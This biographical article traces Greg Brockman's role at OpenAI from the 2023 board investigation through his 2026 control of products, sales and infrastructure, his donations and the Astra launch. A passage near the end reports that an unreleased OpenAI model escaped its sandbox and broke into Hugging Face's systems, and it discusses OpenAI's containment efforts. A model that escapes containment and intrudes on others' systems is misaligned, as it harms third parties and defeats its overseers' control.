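The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected the firing to destabilize the company. Sutskever later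 agreed that the process was "rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience.

WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This supports Brockman's view that the dispute was mainly about people.

The firm's conclusions about Brockman himself are less clear. The summary names only Altman in the finding about trust. According to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down between the old board and "Sam and Greg", but OODA Loop (2024) quotes him describing a breakdown between the board and "Mr. Altman" alone. WilmerHale examined the management issues raised with the old board, which should have included Sutskever's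 memo on Brockman, but OpenAI published no finding on bullying, Murati's complaint or the requests to rein Brockman in.

The board endorsed the decision to rehire both men and expressed full confidence in them. This is some evidence in their favor, because the directors knew the findings. But Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman and Brockman back, so a different conclusion would have been awkward for them. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but was too far removed by then to judge the investigation. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that no written report had come out, though many employees had expected one. Publishing the findings on Brockman would show whether the firm had cleared him or had barely considered him.

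### The 2024 leave

On 5 August 2024, Brockman announced on X that he was taking a sabbatical until the end of the year. The South China Morning Post reported that he presented it as his first chance to relax since co-founding OpenAI. At the same time, John Schulman, another co-founder, was leaving for Anthropic, and the product executive Peter Deng had also left. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, treated all three as one leadership shake-up.

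The Wall Street Journal reported a different reason that September. Seetharaman wrote that complaints about Brockman had continued into 2024, and that he and Altman had agreed he should take time off. If that is right, the leave was partly a response to the same problem that had reached the board a year earlier. Brockman may also have wanted a rest after almost nine years at OpenAI. Messages between the two men from that summer would show who first suggested the leave.

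Stratechery asked Brockman in 2026 whether the leave was linked to the events of November 2023. He gave his explanation about unresolved tensions and did not mention the leave. He offered to go into more detail, but the next question was about ChatGPT. His answer neither confirms nor contradicts the Journal's report.

By the time Brockman returned, the two executives known to have taken concerns about him to the board had both left OpenAI. Sutskever had gone in May to found his own company, as Fortune (2024) noted, and Murati left in September, during Brockman's leave. The Information reported that Altman had consolidated his power during that leave, and described Brockman's expected return as a test of whether the two could coexist. Altman had called Brockman a partner in running the company less than a year earlier.

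Brockman had returned by 12 November 2024, about seven weeks early. He was still president and had no board seat. He and Altman were reportedly working out a new role for him focused on major technical challenges. Within a year, Fortune (2025) described him as the executive in charge of OpenAI's data-center expansion.

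## His work and authority at OpenAI since November 2024

In the two years after his leave, Brockman went from building up OpenAI's compute to running its products, its sales and most of its daily operations. He gained most of his 2026 duties when another executive fell ill or left, so people disagree about whether OpenAI planned this arrangement.

### Compute, then products

Brockman told reporters in July 2026 that he had spent the previous year "very focused" on "the compute side and on the model execution side", according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The compute side included the data-center expansion and, by his account, close work with chip suppliers. OpenAI was also designing its own chip, Jalapeño. He told Stratechery that the company had been advising hardware makers since 2017 but some ignored the advice, and that an in-house program let it build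 exactly what it thought best. Nvidia remained OpenAI's preferred supplier.

About a month before a deadline for the chip's design, one of OpenAI's models produced some optimizations that the engineers knew to be correct but had not studied. They used the remaining time to get more. When they later read the changes, they found several from their own list that they would never have reached. Brockman thought this was safe because the team had written the design so that they could verify it. He credited the chip to a dedicated team and did not describe his own role.

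Brockman began running OpenAI's products in April 2026, filling in for Fidji Simo when she became ill and went on medical leave. eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role* recounts that Simo, the former chief executive of Instacart, had joined OpenAI in 2025 to oversee its products and business, which let Altman concentrate on research and infrastructure.

In mid-May he formally took over product strategy. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* cites a memo Wired obtained, in which he told staff that OpenAI was combining its product work "to win across both consumer and enterprise". The plan was to merge ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the developer API into one platform for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The company said at the time that Simo had worked on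 the reorganization and would return.

Particle News lists four product groups under Brockman. Thibault Sottiaux, who had been leading Codex, got the core product and platform. Nick Turley moved to enterprise customers, Ashley Alexander took consumer products, and Vijaye Raji took infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth.

By then OpenAI had been cutting projects for months. The Next Web traces the cuts to December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to refocus on ChatGPT. OpenAI then shut down the video generator Sora, which used a lot of compute relative to its revenue, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed as a result. OpenAI also halted its science program and shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT. On a podcast, Brockman said OpenAI did not have enough compute even for a personal assistant and Codex. He told Stratechery that Sora was amazing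 technology, but that OpenAI couldn't put an entertainment product ahead of its other work.

Altman had called for the policy before Brockman ran products, and Simo had also told staff to drop the "side quests". Brockman had spent 2025 working on the compute shortage that forced the cuts, and he has defended them in public since.

### Sales and the August departures

Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) reported that Simo gave up her full-time job on 9 July for a part-time advisory one. OpenAI did not plan to replace her. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026), citing CNBC, described Brockman as the company's "new second-in-command". He took over only some of Simo's duties, while Sarah Friar, who runs finance, and Jason Kwon, who runs strategy, took others. Denise Dresser, the chief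 revenue officer, began reporting to Brockman.

Brockman already oversaw the sales organization in early July, a month before the departures that drew most of the attention (Fortune, 2026). Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, said on 11 August that he was leaving to "start something new" (Forlini, 2026). Dresser left two days later, after about eight months in the job. *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (Axios, 2026) reports that she had been covering for both Lightcap and Simo, so she left a bigger gap than her title suggests.

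Her successor is Dali Rajic, formerly president of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Josh Kushner, an investor in OpenAI, introduced Rajic to the company, and a source told Fortune that Brockman decided to hire him.

Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had "made the difficult decision to leave", but The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported in November that Brockman had called her in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending. The Information's version is more likely, because executives who learn they are losing their jobs often announce the departure as their own choice, and Brockman had a replacement ready the same day. Dresser did not respond to Fortune's questions.

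### What he runs, and his title

Brockman now oversees ChatGPT, Codex and the rest of OpenAI's consumer and enterprise products, along with sales, advertising and the infrastructure build-out, according to *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*, The Verge's August 2026 podcast interview with its reporter Hayden Field. Field called him in effect the day-to-day operational leader. He reports to Altman, who remains chief executive and who Field said was concentrating on the company's direction and the stock listing.

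Research is the main area Brockman does not run. Mark Chen heads it, and Altman has stayed closely involved. Brockman still has some influence over it. In August he promoted Joy Jiao to head of life sciences, a research-focused job. He probably has more influence through compute, because researchers and product teams compete for the same chips, and he is responsible for much of the infrastructure and all of the products.

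Brockman's exact title is "President and Co-Founder", the wording OpenAI (2026) used when it announced Rajic's appointment on 13 August. "CEO of Applications", which Wikipedia's page on OpenAI also lists for him, was Simo's title. OpenAI changed hers to CEO of AGI deployment before she left, and it has not given Brockman either title. Most likely, someone saw him take over her work and assumed he had taken her title too.

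Brockman says he has given up hands-on work for management, and it would be hard to run four product groups and a sales force any other way. *OpenAI*, an organization chart by Palazzolo that The Information last updated on 16 July 2026, is also out of date in describing him as spending most of his time writing code.

### A planned reorganization or an unstable company

Brockman's explanation to Stratechery was that the right team for one phase of a company's growth is sometimes the wrong one for the next. He said he had spent 2026 building a leadership team for the phase ahead. He told CNBC that OpenAI had been through several eras with different leaders while he and Altman stayed, and that these changes had made the company stronger.

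Parekh (2026) largely agrees in *AI*, a newsletter post. He thinks OpenAI is turning from a research lab with celebrity executives into an operating company with one operator. Fewer layers of management mean faster decisions, and fewer executives mean lower costs before a listing. A source told Axios, more harshly, that OpenAI was finally clearing out leaders who had underperformed. Brockman said nothing like that in public, and he praised Dresser's work when he announced her replacement.

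The argument about phases explains only some of the departures. It fits Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran the science program, because OpenAI had cut what they were working on. It fits Dresser if Brockman pushed her out. But Simo and the marketing chief, Kate Rouch, had both gone on medical leave, and Lightcap says he wanted to found something. OpenAI can plan around departures like these, but it didn't cause them as part of a strategy. Field made a similar point about Brockman, who she thought had no master plan for gathering power but ended up with a lot of it.

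Field's sources, who study technology IPOs, told her that some turnover is normal before a company goes public. But they found it unusual that so many senior people left OpenAI within a few months, since executives know how that looks to investors. She took Brockman's remarks about resilience mostly as something he had to say. She also expected trouble among the groups he now runs, because the health, personal finance and enterprise software teams handle data very differently and all want compute, so he would have to disappoint some of them.

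The worry about relying on one person is reasonable, because OpenAI left Simo's post empty and gave much of its work to Brockman, who already had a large job. A source told Axios that he was "a founder in founder mode" and was meeting more customers and teams than ever, which suggests that he is not delegating much. He also avoided this kind of work at Stripe.

But people now know what he is in charge of, unlike in 2023, when his role as president was loosely defined. The product groups and the sales team also each have a leader below him.

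The business results don't yet show whether his management works. Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers rose 32 percent in July from the month before, but he had taken over sales only that month and Dresser was still running them. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that he told a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, on 4 November that most of OpenAI's revenue came from businesses and that the company expected to be ready to list in 2027. The business share had exceeded the target of half by the end of the year, but Friar had told investors in mid-August that enterprise revenue was already larger than consumer revenue, before Rajic could have changed anything.

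At the conference, Brockman called the first half of the year quite difficult, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026). OpenAI had already postponed its listing once, and he was less definite about it than some headlines suggested. Asked whether the company would be ready next year, he said only that he thought so, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

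The case for the cuts is stronger than the case for the departures. A company short of compute should drop products that use a lot of it and earn little. There is much less evidence that OpenAI needed to lose so many senior people at once, or that one person should take on so much of their work. If Rajic and the four product heads are still at OpenAI when it goes public, and can settle most disputes without Brockman, Parekh's reading will look right. The listing documents should also help, because OpenAI will have to tell investors in them how far it depends on Brockman.

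### Political donations

Brockman has also become one of Donald Trump's largest donors. He gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., according to The Verge. MAGA Inc. is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. He and his wife also promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC formed in 2025 to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributes that figure to the group and says it has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to data-center construction. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that by the end of September 2026, after a backlash, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million because it was "so much of a distraction".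 These sums come from press reports and Leading the Future's own statement, and the two groups' Federal Election Commission filings would show exactly what he paid and when. Altman has said Brockman gave in a personal capacity. Field thought that distinction would be harder to maintain now that Brockman runs the company day to day, and that the donations might help OpenAI with the Trump administration while angering its employees.

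### Astra and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI announced its Astra model on 3 September 2026, with Brockman as the public face of the launch. He told Stratechery that it was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 graphics chips. Its main advance was in using a computer as a person does, through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Until then, an AI system usually needed a custom connector for each program, and many programs had no way to attach one. Brockman said Astra was close to a universal connector. The model also scored nearly perfectly on some of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

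Brockman called Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model yet" and said that much of its compute had gone into safety and alignment, though he gave no figure. A model that can operate any program can also do more damage when it misbehaves, so companies would need ways to limit and track what it does. He said OpenAI was still working on those controls.

Brockman decides which products reach users and oversees much of the infrastructure behind them, so he is answerable for the safeguards around products and for a good part of OpenAI's own security. He seems to accept a broad version of this responsibility. Speaking about AI-written code, he said that people must stay accountable for the systems they create, because "you're responsible for what happens at your company". He does not run research, so he is not the main person responsible for how OpenAI trains its models to behave.

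Earlier in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Brockman first defended OpenAI by saying it had been running the model inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate software. The interviewer replied that OpenAI clearly hadn't tested the sandbox well enough. He added that OpenAI had been discussing the dangers of cyber-capable models since February, when it set up a program to give trusted defenders access to them. He asked why, if it saw the danger coming, it hadn't used its models to check its own defenses.

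Brockman answered that earlier models would have found much less. He conceded that a couple of months sooner "could have also been the time", but thought OpenAI would have made far less progress. The interviewer called this "kind of a valid point", then asked how a company avoids always waiting for a better model. Brockman said that early in the year OpenAI had assigned some of its best engineers to build a new sandbox, as secure as they could make it on cloud infrastructure.

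This last point helps him less than he may have intended. It shows that OpenAI took the risk seriously before the incident, but also that it knew its existing sandboxes might not be good enough. He did not say whether the model that reached Hugging Face had been running in the new sandbox. Either the new design failed, or OpenAI was testing a dangerous model without its best protection. The incident report and the dates when teams moved to the new sandbox would show which happened. The argument about weaker models is better, but it concerns searching for hidden flaws. OpenAI could have had people test the sandbox without waiting for Astra.

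If Brockman's account is accurate, the changes are substantial. He said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. It also had Astra look for weaknesses in those systems while they were running and help fix those it found. He said teams now work together more closely and hold themselves to higher standards, though this is harder to check.

### Safety as the bottleneck

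Brockman also said OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements" that have to advance together, and that the first three are "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". In other words, OpenAI could soon build more powerful models faster than it could make them safe enough to use. By the end of September there was some evidence for this, because Chen said OpenAI had paused training its latest model. He also said it now monitored its training runs.

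The staffing record is less encouraging. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during the summer, as did Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganization. No public evidence shows that these people left because of Brockman, or that the safety teams reported to him. But OpenAI lost several experienced safety staff within weeks, and a company that expects safety to limit its progress has a strong reason to keep such people.

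In November The Information reported that Brockman was pushing OpenAI toward cybersecurity and toward a showdown over AI safety. The two are closely connected because a model that can find weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker. At Stratechery he had argued against limiting such models to a few users, because defenders would lose time they could have spent fixing their systems. That is a serious argument, and someone who cares a great deal about safety could make it. It is also convenient for an executive with a sales target and a new sales chief from a cybersecurity company. The case for wide access would be stronger if OpenAI published evidence that defenders had fixed important flaws before attackers got comparable models.

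The commercial pressure on him has since grown. In *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, Constantin (2026) reported on 4 December that Brockman had written a memo making "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure, when its sales growth had reportedly stalled. The phrase presumably means that money earned soon counts for more than the same amount later. By that measure, every month that OpenAI holds back a model for safety work has a cost. OpenAI could still pursue revenue within firm safety limits, but someone has to be able to enforce those limits when Brockman wants to release a product.
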